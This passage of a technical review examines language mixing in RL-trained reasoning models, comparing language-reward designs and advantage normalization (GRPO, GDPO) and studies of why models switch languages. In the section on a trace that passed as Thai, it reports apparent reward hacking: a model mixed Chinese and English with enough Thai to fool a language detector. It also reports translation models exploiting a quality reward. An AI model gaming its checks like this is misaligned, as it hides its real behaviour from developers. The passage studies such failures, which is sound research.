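The methods described so far add the language bonus to the rest of the reward, so wrong answers earn it too. A developer can instead gate the bonus, giving it only if some other condition holds. Wang, Liu and colleagues use two gates. A response with the wrong format or heavy repetition gets 0. Otherwise, a wrong answer gets 0.1 and a correct answer gets 1, or 1.1 if enough lines are in the target language.

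The reward amounts closely resemble Mistral's, but the incentives differ. A model receives the gated bonus only when it answers correctly, so the bonus adds little expected reward on problems it rarely solves. Leaving the target language increases expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than about 11% of its current value, rather than by more than about 11 percentage points as in Mistral's scheme.

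A third option is to multiply the two scores. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) does this for length, multiplying an emotion-recognition model's accuracy score by a factor that falls as its list of emotion words grows. The model had learned to list many words because extra words raised the chance of a match and the metric did not penalize synonyms. The same approach to language would multiply the correctness reward by the share of words in the target language. A correct answer with 5% foreign words would score 0.95, and a wrong answer would score 0 regardless of its language.

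The calculated gains below are what it takes for leaving to pay, at three levels of success in the target language.

| Reward design | Solves 20% | Solves 50% | Solves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.1 added, complete switch | 11.1 points | 11.1 points | 11.1 points |
| Bonus of 0.1 for correct answers only, complete switch | 2.2 points | 5.6 points | 8.9 points |
| Word share added, 5% foreign words | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
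| Word share multiplied by correctness, 5% foreign words | 1.1 points | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |

Gating and multiplying put correctness first, but they protect the target language less on hard problems. Multiplication also fails if rewards can be negative. For example, *FEVO* gives −1.5 for a wrong answer. Multiplying that by a language score of 0.5 would give −0.75, so mixing languages would reduce the penalty for a wrong answer.

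*FEVO* adds its language penalty to the reward and uses a gate only for format. A response in the wrong format gets −2.0 without having its answer checked, while a correct answer in the right format gets 2.0. In the right format, a correct answer scores 3.5 more than a wrong one, so heavy language mixing, which is penalized by 0.5, increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5/3.5, or about 14 percentage points. *Jais 3* uses a milder method than a gate for instruction following. It subtracts penalties from the share of instructions that the response satisfies, and caps the total for four kinds of severe failure.

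### What GRPO does to a small bonus

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, so expected reward alone doesn't determine what the model learns. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, always correctly, and six of the responses keep to the target language. Under *Magistral*'s weights, those six earn 1.1 each and the other two earn 1.0. The average is 1.075, so the consistent responses are 0.025 above it and the others are 0.075 below.

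The standard deviation of these rewards is only 0.043. Standard GRPO divides by it, which gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. A bonus of 0.001 or 10 would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation is proportional to the bonus. So when every answer is right, the weight that the developer chose for language doesn't affect the advantages. The exception is an extremely small bonus, for which the tiny constant that programs often add to the denominator would matter.

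The language reward still affects advantages when some answers are right and others wrong, but its effect is smaller. Suppose another group has four right and four wrong answers, and three responses in each set of four are language-consistent. Correctness then accounts for most of the standard deviation. A right, consistent response has an advantage of +1.05, and a right, inconsistent one has +0.83. The gap of 0.22 is about a tenth of the 2.31 in the group where all the answers were right. As a model improves and more of its groups are entirely correct, the language reward can therefore gain influence without a change to its weight.

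When all eight answers are wrong, an added language bonus also gives the six consistent responses an advantage of +0.58, so the update makes those wrong responses more likely. If the bonus were given only to correct answers, all eight would receive the same reward.

Mistral subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of all the advantages in the minibatch (the set of responses used for one update) rather than the group's own, so every group in the minibatch is scaled by the same amount. The next table shows the result for a minibatch split equally between the two groups described above.

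| Method | All right: consistent / inconsistent | Half right: right and consistent / right but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by group's standard deviation | +0.58 / −1.73 | +1.05 / +0.83 |
| No division | +0.025 / −0.075 | +0.475 / +0.375 |
| Divide by minibatch's standard deviation | +0.08 / −0.23 | +1.48 / +1.17 |

In the last row, language makes the same difference of 0.31 in both groups, and the 0.1 bonus keeps its size relative to correctness. This requires the minibatch to contain some groups with both right and wrong answers. If every answer in the minibatch were right, its standard deviation would be as small as the group's, and the advantages would return to +0.58 and −1.73.

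Mistral also discards groups in which every response has zero advantage. The formal condition for keeping a group is that at least two of its rewards differ, though *Magistral* describes the discarded groups as those whose answers are all right or all wrong. The eight correct responses meet the condition because two of them missed the language bonus, so they stay in training and the model learns only about language from them. A filter based only on correctness would discard them.

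### Normalizing each reward separately

Researchers at Nvidia have proposed a more general remedy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that GRPO can give the same advantages to quite different sets of rewards. Take two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them −0.71 and +0.71. If the other earns both rewards, it gives them −0.71 and +0.71 again. (These are not −1 and +1 because the paper uses the version of the standard deviation that divides by *n* − 1.)

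Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results:

$$A_j = w_1 A_{1,j} + \dots + w_n A_{n,j}$$

Here *A*₁,ⱼ is the number of standard deviations by which response *j* is above or below the group mean on reward 1. A final step rescales the totals across the whole batch. In the two-response example, the response that earns both rewards now gets +1.41 instead of +0.71.

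GDPO applies the weights after the division, so the division can't cancel them, which helps with a language bonus. On the same mixed batch as before, with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for language, GDPO gives consistent responses in the all-correct group about +0.09 and inconsistent ones about −0.27. In the half-correct group, right answers get +1.49 if they are consistent and +1.13 if not. These results are close to those of Mistral's method, which suggests that Mistral had already avoided much of the problem.

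GDPO does not preserve every distinction between responses. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives no signal, and they state that GDPO would give one. But the two normalized rewards are opposites and cancel out when weighted equally. GDPO would distinguish these responses only if the weights differed, and in that case GRPO would too.

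The paper's experiments cover format, length and code errors, not language. In one, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format, while GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy and 0% correct format.

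That last result shows a risk of removing the division to keep a small bonus small. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the format reward in groups where the correctness scores are equal. Without the division, the format reward may have been too weak to learn from. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to unstable training.

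Their experiments on length tested whether changing a reward's weight has the effect developers expect. A 7-billion-parameter model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME problems, and only cutting it to 0.25 made a clear difference. The researchers explain that a model tends to maximize whichever reward is easier, almost regardless of the weights. A language reward might behave the same way if writing in the right language is easier than solving the problem.

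Gating the length reward, so that the model earned it only for correct answers, worked better. Under GDPO, gating raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share over the limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. The break-even figures imply a similar tradeoff for language, with higher accuracy but less control over which language the model uses.

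Nvidia's researchers invented GDPO and ran the comparison themselves. Its advantage is uneven, since with three rewards for programming, the two methods produced programs that passed about the same share of tests, though GDPO's had fewer errors. Other papers have started to use GDPO, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to reason with a search engine.

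### A share or a threshold

A language reward can be proportional to the share of target-language text, or it can be a fixed bonus above a threshold. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* compares the two on Ukrainian arithmetic problems. The threshold version gives 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian and the response is longer than ten tokens, a condition meant to rule out very short responses written only to earn the bonus. The results were nearly the same. The proportional reward gave 62.5% accuracy and 81.6% Ukrainian words, and the threshold gave 62.1% and 85.0%. With the threshold, a response could be almost half English and still earn the full bonus, but the average share of Ukrainian stayed well above the required half.

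Wang, Liu and colleagues did find a difference, using a threshold that rises during training. It starts at 10% of lines in the target language. Every 40 steps, they check whether at least 90% of the correct, properly formatted responses reach the threshold, and if so they raise it by 10 points, up to 95%. Once nearly every response earns the bonus, the bonus no longer distinguishes between responses in a group, and raising the threshold makes it informative again.

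When they rewarded the share of text in the target language from the start, the model switched to that language faster, but its accuracy was lower than with the rising threshold throughout training. They suggest that the model gave up English before it had learned to reason well in the other language. The rising threshold's advantage may therefore come from its gradual schedule rather than from the use of a threshold.

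### A trace that passed as Thai

In the same paper, published in July 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues report what appears to be reward hacking of a language detector. They had reproduced M-Thinker, a rival method that combines a reward for the language of the whole response with one for how well the reasoning aligns with English reasoning. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scores the alignment.

The trained model answered a Thai probability question correctly, but its trace mixed Thai, Chinese and English, often within a single sentence, and included a few Korean words. One fraction was written in English, with "number of favorable" over "total number". The researchers ran langdetect, a widely used language classifier, on the whole response, and it returned Thai with a score of 0.9999995.

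That score is the classifier's confidence that Thai is the best single label for the text, not the proportion of the text that is in Thai. Thai can remain the best label even when the text contains a great deal of Chinese and English. This trace would still have passed if the developer had required a confidence of 0.99 instead of 0.9.

The researchers think the model learned to reason in the languages it was better at, which raised its score from the judge, while including enough Thai to pass the language detector. One trace can't establish that, and they had an interest in showing a competitor's weakness, but they also give broader evidence. When they required 95% of a response's lines to be in the target language for it to count as consistent, instead of 80%, the proportion of M-Thinker's responses that were both correct and consistent fell from 38.2% to 22.9%, a much steeper drop than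 for their own method. Many of its responses therefore contained a moderate amount of another language.

The weak detector alone did not cause this. The researchers also trained a model with a whole-response language bonus of 0.1 but no alignment judge, and found the bonus "largely effective". The problem appeared when the judge's reward gave the model an incentive to exploit the gap in the detector. A language reward is therefore hard to test in isolation, because a detector that works well in one recipe may fail when a developer adds another reward.

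*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a related failure in machine translation. Models trained to translate into Chinese often produced text that was not Chinese at all, because such text still scored well on one of the rewards for translation quality. A large penalty for any output that langdetect did not identify as Chinese made the failure less common under every training method tested. This check works well for catching output in the wrong language, but it would have missed the Thai trace.

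Wang, Liu and colleagues score each line partly to close that gap, but a model could still pack its English into a few very long lines. When they checked their own model, its longest lines were longer than those of the model with the plain bonus in four of the five languages, averaging 223 tokens against 184 in French. But langdetect assigned at least 96.7% of these lines to the target language, and in a separate check DeepSeek-V3 classified at most 1.6% as mixing languages. The second check is more convincing because it does not use the detector that the model was trained against. Neither check would detect single English words scattered across ordinary lines, which a line-by-line classifier also misses.

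## When and why reasoning models mix languages

In January 2025, users of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 noticed that it sometimes switched to Chinese, Persian or another language even when the question was in English, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes*. OpenAI did not explain why. Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was among several people who pointed to the amount of Chinese in the training data. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, said he preferred doing mathematics in Chinese because each digit is a single syllable, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's newest AI model is switching languages to Chinese and others*, and suggested that the model had formed its own associations in training. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind suspected that the cause was the outside firms that label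 data for AI companies. His post of 9 January, which TechSpot reproduces, described models switching to Chinese in the middle of hard reasoning.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check any of this. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Gizmodo, called such an observation about a deployed system "impossible to back up" because the models are opaque. Researchers have since studied models they can run themselves, and the best-documented of these rarely switch languages on English problems, as o1 did. When Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview English problems, only 0.6% of its responses contained a switch, compared with 77.4% on the Chinese versions. When open models mix languages, they usually switch from another language into English or, less often, Chinese.

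### Which questions set it off

Wang, Lange and colleagues tested about a dozen reasoning models on two sets of questions. The first contains logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They used these puzzles in six languages and at seven levels of difficulty, from two characters to eight. The second contains multiple-choice exam questions in 18 subjects, which they chose from a larger set available in 15 languages.

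Questions in English or Chinese mostly produced traces in the same language. Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese questions produced more mixed traces, with English or Chinese in the intermediate steps, though the final answers usually returned to the language of the question. The amount of mixing did not simply follow how rare a language is online. For DeepSeek's R1, the entropy of the traces, which is higher when the languages are more evenly mixed, was 0.48 on French puzzles, 0.22 on Hindi ones, 0.06 on Arabic ones and 0.01 on Japanese ones. (A value near zero could also mean that R1 dropped Japanese altogether.)

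The models mixed languages more on harder questions. On the puzzles, entropy mostly rose with the number of characters. On the exam questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces had an entropy of 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. The entropy of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rose from 0.51 to 0.84 over the same levels.

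Science and mathematics also produced more mixing than the humanities and social sciences. Wang, Lange and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups, so they attribute the gap to technical content rather than difficulty. Formulas may account for part of the gap, because the language classifier is unreliable on lines that are mostly symbols. But formulas can hardly explain the trend on the puzzles, which are written in ordinary prose.

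Trace length is a more serious complication. Harder questions get longer traces, and a model that changes language partway through and doesn't switch back will write a larger share of foreign text the longer it continues. Li and colleagues found that longer responses from QwQ-32B-Preview had somewhat more switches per token and a larger fraction of text in the other language, so long traces don't mix more only because they offer more chances to switch. But most of those long responses were to hard problems. Neither study varied length while holding difficulty fixed, or the reverse, so their data don't show whether models mix languages because a problem is hard or because they have been writing for a long time.

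*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) suggests that models don't always fall back on English. It collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages. English was usually the dominant language in traces that mixed languages, but for questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai it was often Chinese, which is unrelated to all three and shares no script with them. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that in Hindi, the Llama model wrote more Latin script as the puzzles got harder. The results may differ only because the two studies used different models. If so, the language a model falls back on depends on the model as well as the question.

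### What the switches look like

Li and colleagues read QwQ-32B-Preview's responses and sorted its language switches into four patterns. In the most common, the model inserts a short phrase from the other language, apparently for precision or brevity. In one Chinese trace, for example, it uses the English word "undefined" to describe division by zero. The English word is one token, while the two obvious Chinese equivalents are two tokens each, and one of them can also mean "meaningless" in the everyday sense.

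In another pattern, the model uses English for technical terms, such as "polynomial long division". In a third, it uses English for stock reasoning phrases, including "maybe" before a new idea and "Final Answer" before the result. Sometimes the model switches entirely from Chinese to English after getting stuck. In one trace, it suggests in Chinese that the problem may contain an error, then continues in English with "perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4". These complete switches occur mostly on hard problems, which the model often still fails to solve.

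Li and colleagues based the four patterns on their interpretation of examples and don't report how many switches fit each one. They suggest that the model switches languages completely "to clear its mind", but this is a guess about something they didn't measure.

Lin and Jurgens report that models also mix languages when handling the question itself, often translating part of it into a language with more training data or quoting its original wording in a trace written in another language. A detector would count such a quotation as mixing, though a reader might find it helpful.

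### Comparing stages of training

To find out when mixing begins, Li and colleagues gave the 500 MATH500 problems to models from successive stages of training. They prompted the models without reasoning training to write out long solutions, so that trace lengths would be similar. The table gives their results on Chinese problems. For the lengths in the last column, they cut responses off at 4,096 tokens.

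| Model | Training | Responses with a switch | Tokens per switch | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base | 14.8% | 668 | 1,041 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and human preferences | 8.8% | 1,987 | 672 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 217 | 1,580 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 586 | 3,420 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Examples and human preferences | 8.4% | 3,575 | 1,441 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 7,049 | 1,863 |
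| DeepSeek-R1 | Cold start and RLVR | 27.1% | 688 | 2,413 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on human-approved responses, which are nearly all in one language, suppresses mixing, and that RLVR brings it out. The main evidence is the jump from 8.8% to 77.4%. Response length explains little of this jump. The instruct model's responses were less than half as long as the preview model's, despite the prompting, but the preview model also switched languages about nine times as often per token.

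Response length matters much more for the later QwQ-32B. It mixed languages in twice as many responses as the base model, but its responses were about three times as long, and it switched only slightly more often per token (once every 586 tokens, compared with once every 668). Most of the increase could come from the longer responses. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had added some constraint on language by then.

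DeepSeek's models fit the conclusion worst. R1-Zero is the closest to a pure test because it had no cold start. It mixed languages in only slightly more responses than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, and switched half as often per token. R1 mixed languages far more than R1-Zero, despite its language reward. Li and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding explains this anomaly, but they used it for every model in the table, so it would have to distort R1-Zero's results more than the others'. The base model for R1 and R1-Zero doesn't resolve the question, because its responses rambled and often failed to stop, and Li and colleagues left it out of their interpretation.

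These are finished models from companies that changed several things between releases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models usually go through supervised stages too, and call their claim about RLVR preliminary.

### Checkpoints from a single run

Checkpoints from a single training run avoid that problem because they differ only in the amount of reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues studied a run that applied GRPO to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate R1's traces). They tested each checkpoint on English MATH500 problems.

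| Training step | Mixed responses | Score, mixed | Score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

Li and colleagues argue that GRPO reinforces language mixing because mixed responses "consistently outperform" the rest. The figures fit this argument up to step 800, but at step 1,200 single-language responses scored higher, and mixing still spread further.

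The sample also looks small. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 responses per checkpoint. If so, only nine responses at step 1,200 were in one language. Li and colleagues say they compared responses within groups, each made up of responses to the same question, but the distances they publish from the group average match the distances from the average of all responses at the checkpoint. Unless all the responses were to a single question, they were therefore comparing responses to different questions, and mixed-language responses may have scored higher because they came from easier ones.

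This model also had an unusual starting point, switching languages in a quarter of its responses before the run began. By the end, it switched in all of them. In the same paper, two larger models distilled from R1 never switched on English MATH500 problems. The model's small size may explain the difference. Until someone repeats the measurement with more responses, it is better evidence that mixing can grow during RLVR than that mixing raised the scores.

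In Lin and Jurgens's data, the link between language mixing and accuracy depends on the kind of mixing. Their statistical analysis adjusts for differences in overall ability between models, in resources between languages and in difficulty between questions. In their first collection, how densely a trace switched languages had no significant relation to whether the answer was right. In a larger set of more than 80,000 traces, which includes models they had fine-tuned, dense switching was associated with wrong answers, while a more even mix of languages, traces mostly in English and switches to words with the correct meaning were associated with right ones. These are also correlations, and a model may switch more because it is already struggling with the question.

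### Watching whole traces drift

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* comes closer to an experiment. The researchers translated the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems, into five languages. They retranslated sentences that fell below a quality threshold and used a program to check that every number was preserved. Then they trained three small models on one language at a time, rewarding only correct answers. The table gives the share of words in the question's language after training, with the gain in accuracy in brackets.

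| Language | OLMo 2 (1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

OLMo 2, trained mostly on English, drifted out of every other language. Llama and Qwen stayed in Chinese and Japanese, and mostly stayed in Korean. The researchers summarize the drift as small in languages with a lot of training text, moderate in Korean, and severe in Thai and Ukrainian.

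The results of the four runs with Thai and Ukrainian are less orderly. Llama stopped reasoning in Ukrainian but continued in Thai, while Qwen did the reverse, sticking to Ukrainian almost perfectly. The researchers note the inconsistency but don't explain it.

Larger models behaved much like smaller models in the same family. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went from about 81% Chinese words to 0.3%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama kept more than 90% of its words in Chinese or Korean. Size alone evidently doesn't prevent a model from switching languages, but nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model as large as R1.

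Qwen used much less Korean when it was trained on harder problems. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, its answers to similar test problems were 94.0% Korean. When the researchers added about 7,000 harder problems, the share after the same number of steps was 14.5%. On the harder MATH500 test, the Korean share fell from 86.5% to 2.1%, and accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on Korean translations of worked solutions to the same easy and hard problems, instead of using reinforcement learning. This model's answers remained 96.8% Korean on GSM8K and 94.5% on MATH500. Hard problems therefore don't make a model switch to English if it has Korean solutions to imitate. The switch requires both hard problems and a reward that ignores the language. However, the fine-tuned model learned less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, and solved only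 30.9% of the MATH500 problems.

The drift away from Korean also appeared on questions outside mathematics. On a Korean general-knowledge test, the model trained on harder problems wrote 23.4% of its words in Korean, compared with 71.6% for the model trained only on GSM8K. The model trained on harder problems scored 33.4% and the other 31.5%, a difference too small to show that English had helped.

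### Explanation: the balance of languages in the training text

Delangue's guess about o1 seems plausible. Most open models were trained on far more English than any other language, with Chinese second for those from Chinese companies, and these are the two languages their reasoning traces most often switch to. OLMo 2's results are also consistent with it.

Wang, Lange and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to look for evidence of this balance inside the models. A language model builds up its next token over many layers, and the logit lens converts the intermediate state at each layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. The researchers recorded only the script of that token. For Hindi puzzles in the Llama model distilled from R1, Latin script dominated the intermediate layers, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the last few. As the puzzles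 got harder, Latin script became more common both in the layers and in the written reasoning trace.

Across the difficulty levels, the correlation between the two was between 0.88 and 0.94 for Hindi in three models, and between 0.72 and 0.996 for Arabic. But each correlation rests on at most seven points, and any two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate strongly over so few points, whether or not one causes the other. The last layers also determine the written token directly, so some agreement is built in. In addition, text in Latin script isn't necessarily English. The analysis does make it plausible that a Hindi trace slips into English because of a preference the model already had. It doesn't show where that preference came from, and Wang, Lange and colleagues say they did not trace it to training.

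Testing the effect of the pretraining language mix would require varying it while keeping everything else the same. None of these studies did that, and it would be expensive. OLMo 2 differs from Llama and Qwen in size, data and tuning as well as in its share of English. The balance of languages in pretraining also fails to predict the Thai and Ukrainian results, unless Llama was trained on unusually little Ukrainian and Qwen on unusually little Thai. The study gives no figures for either.

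### Explanation: better reasoning in one language

The balance of languages in the training text might matter only because it makes a model better at reasoning in English. RLVR would then favour English traces because they reach the correct answer more often.

The irregular Thai results are some of the best evidence that switching to English can raise accuracy. The Thai and Ukrainian runs used the same model, training method and problems. Before training, Qwen solved 36.6% of the problems in Thai and 34.8% in Ukrainian. The Thai run drifted into English and finished at 68.3%, not far below the model's accuracy of about 75% on English questions. The Ukrainian run stayed in Ukrainian and finished at 39.7%.

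A comparison of answers in English and Chinese supports the same conclusion. Before training, the larger OLMo 2 could solve 35.8% of the test problems only in English. After it had drifted into English on Chinese questions, that share fell to 9.9%. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* attributes the drop to the model using its English reasoning on Chinese questions, which seems right.

An accuracy gap between languages does not by itself produce drift. Before training, Qwen's accuracy was 35 to 39 points lower in Korean, Ukrainian, Thai and Japanese than in English, but only the Thai run collapsed. Llama's gap was wider in Korean (33 points) than in Ukrainian (26), yet its output stayed mostly in Korean and switched to English in Ukrainian. Llama also improved without switching. In Thai it gained 16.3 points with 84.1% of its words still Thai, almost as much as it gained in Ukrainian,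 so some of the Ukrainian gain would probably have come without the switch.

The difference between these runs may depend on whether the model happens to try English at all, because reinforcement learning can only reward traces that the model writes. Calculated from the published figures, Llama's highest share of English words before training was in Ukrainian, at 16.0%, and Qwen's was in Thai, at 9.4%. Those were the two runs that collapsed. Qwen's Ukrainian traces were only 0.7% English. However, two matches could be a coincidence, and a low starting share did not prevent collapse in Korean once harder problems were introduced.

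Better evidence comes from making the model's sampling less random during training. A repeat of the Ukrainian run with Llama sampled only from the most probable tokens, those that together make up 80% of the probability at each step. The share of Ukrainian words stayed at 81.9% instead of falling to 0.3%, and accuracy was 64.2% instead of 70.9%. Lowering the randomness in another way had nearly the same result. English traces seem to start out as improbable outputs, which the model has to produce by chance before the reward can favour them.

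Other interventions also link the language of reasoning to accuracy. Wang, Lange and colleagues raised accuracy on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles by forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards for reasoning either in English or in the question's language. They found that reasoning in English had a larger advantage for questions in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for those in French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

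All this explains whole traces in English much better than it explains scattered words. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 90.6% of the MATH500 problems in Chinese and 92.6% in English, yet it switched languages in most of its Chinese responses. On fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam, it did better in Chinese than in English (87.7% against 84.3%) but still kept switching to English, which lowered its score in Li and colleagues' decoding experiment. The switching therefore looks more like a habit that helps on average, and continues where it doesn't help, than a choice of whichever language works better.

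### Explanation: shorter or more exact words

Tiezhen Wang's remark about syllables can't apply literally, because a model generates tokens and extra syllables don't add to its work. Numerals are also the same in English and Chinese mathematical writing. TechSpot quotes Matthew Guzdial, a researcher at the University of Alberta, as saying that to the model "it's all just text". On that view, "undefined" and its Chinese equivalents may simply be tokens that are more or less probable given the preceding text, with no language boundary between them.

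Li and colleagues favour the explanation that models switch languages when a phrase takes fewer tokens or is less ambiguous in the other language. This fits phrase-level switching, the most common pattern they saw, but their evidence is a handful of well-chosen examples. They don't compare the foreign phrases with their translations across all the responses, so nobody knows how often switching saves tokens. QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to MATH500 averaged 2,093 tokens for Chinese questions and 2,224 for English ones, which gives no sign that English uses fewer tokens overall.

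A correctness reward doesn't favor brevity unless a length limit cuts off responses before they reach an answer. It could favor precision if ambiguous terms sometimes lead the reasoning astray. Testing that would require replacing individual terms in otherwise identical traces. Li and colleagues came close to this test by blocking or forcing single language switches, and most of these changes didn't affect whether the final answer was correct. In the MATH500 test data, 1,699 of 2,144 cases were neutral, 241 switches helped and 204 did harm. The typical switch therefore seems neither useful nor harmful when judged by correctness, the only measure the reward uses.

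### Explanation: habits from examples

English phrases such as "Final Answer" in a Chinese solution look copied, and Li and colleagues think some may come from supervised examples. Xiao proposed a similar explanation for o1. Xiaomi removed mixed-language examples from its fine-tuning data, apparently to guard against this.

Distilled models offer a partial test, because they learn by imitating another model's traces. Wang, Lange and colleagues compared three models distilled from R1 with the models they started from. On the logic puzzles, average entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.23 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, from 0.17 to 0.26 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, and from 0.10 to 0.18 for a smaller one. Most of the increase was in languages other than English and Chinese. In Chinese, the 32-billion-parameter model's entropy fell from 0.26 to 0.09.

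Li and colleagues also found less switching on Chinese problems, where the same distilled Qwen model switched once every 1,292 tokens, about half as often as Qwen2.5-32B. Distillation from R1 therefore doesn't increase mixing in every language. It may teach a model to reason in English and Chinese, and so to mix languages when asked a question in French. Wang, Lange and colleagues suspect this, but DeepSeek has not disclosed the languages of the distillation examples. Distillation also made models that had answered briefly reason at length, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the examples' language.

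Before doing any training of their own, Dobler and colleagues found that the base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models regularly reasoned in the language of the question, while the post-trained versions mostly did not. In the post-trained models, Chinese was usually the only language other than English that appeared in at least 2.5% of traces on questions in that language, though the 8-billion-parameter model also reached that level in German and Russian. Both versions had the same pretraining text, so post-training must have caused the difference. Post-training can include both training on examples and reinforcement learning, and this comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

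Examples can also help a model keep using a language. In the Korean control described earlier, the model that imitated Korean solutions continued to write in Korean. But drift doesn't require new examples. Llama's reasoning traces shifted from Ukrainian to English during training that used only Ukrainian questions and a check of the answer.

### Explanation: nothing to stop it

The correctness reward is indifferent to language, and Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, have turned this observation into a theorem. Write *x* for the question, *z* for the trace and *y* for the answer. The chance that the model π gives a particular answer is a sum over all the traces that could lead to it:

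$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

The expected reward depends only on how probable the right answers are. A model can therefore shift probability freely between sets of traces, provided the right answers remain at least as probable. Sullivan and Koller prove that training under such a reward can take a model arbitrarily far from human language without the reward falling. Supervised training on complete examples limits this drift, because the examples include the traces and the loss rises when the model departs from them. This matches the Korean result, in which the model kept to the language under supervised training but not under the reward.

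Their term "language drift" covers any departure from how people write, including garbled or private-seeming phrases, and not just a change from one language to another. They measure it by the statistical distance between the model's output and human text. They doubt that ordinary language mixing counts, since bilingual people do it too.

The theorem shows that drift is possible but doesn't explain why it happens. A reward that ignores language would equally permit drift from English into Ukrainian, which no one has observed. Without any penalty, Qwen kept 99.3% of its Ukrainian, and QwQ-32B-Preview almost never switched out of English. Something else must determine the direction of drift. For whole traces, the best-supported candidate is the advantage of reasoning in English. For scattered words, imitation and the familiarity of certain phrases seem more likely, though there is less evidence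 for this.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift always limits the highest reward a model can reach, and they connect this with the loss of performance that DeepSeek reported from its language reward. The proof supports this connection only weakly. The highest possible reward goes to a model that is completely certain of the most likely answer to every question. People's answers vary, so this certainty alone puts the model infinitely far from human text by Sullivan and Koller's measure. A model could become this certain while writing every trace in flawless Spanish. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that only the answers may change, but argue that this would still count as drift. They also leave open how much a given limit would reduce the reward in practice. The proof therefore has no bearing on whether keeping to Spanish makes a model worse at mathematics, or by how much.

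## Training runs with and without a language reward

In published comparisons of training with and without a language reward, the effect of the reward ranges from no clear loss of accuracy to a loss of 18 percentage points. The large losses occur where the model would otherwise have switched from the target language to English, which suggests that most of the loss comes from reasoning in a weaker language rather than from the extra reward term.

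### DeepSeek's comparison

Guo and colleagues tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. It shared R1's cold-start data and also began to mix languages during reinforcement learning. Its language consistency declined gradually during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Scores on AIME, a mathematics benchmark, were comparable in the two runs, while scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, were slightly lower with the reward.

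DeepSeek published these results only as three graphs, without error bars or final scores. It doesn't say whether it repeated either run, so readers can't tell whether the difference in coding is larger than the normal variation between identical runs. It also doesn't say which languages the training questions were in.

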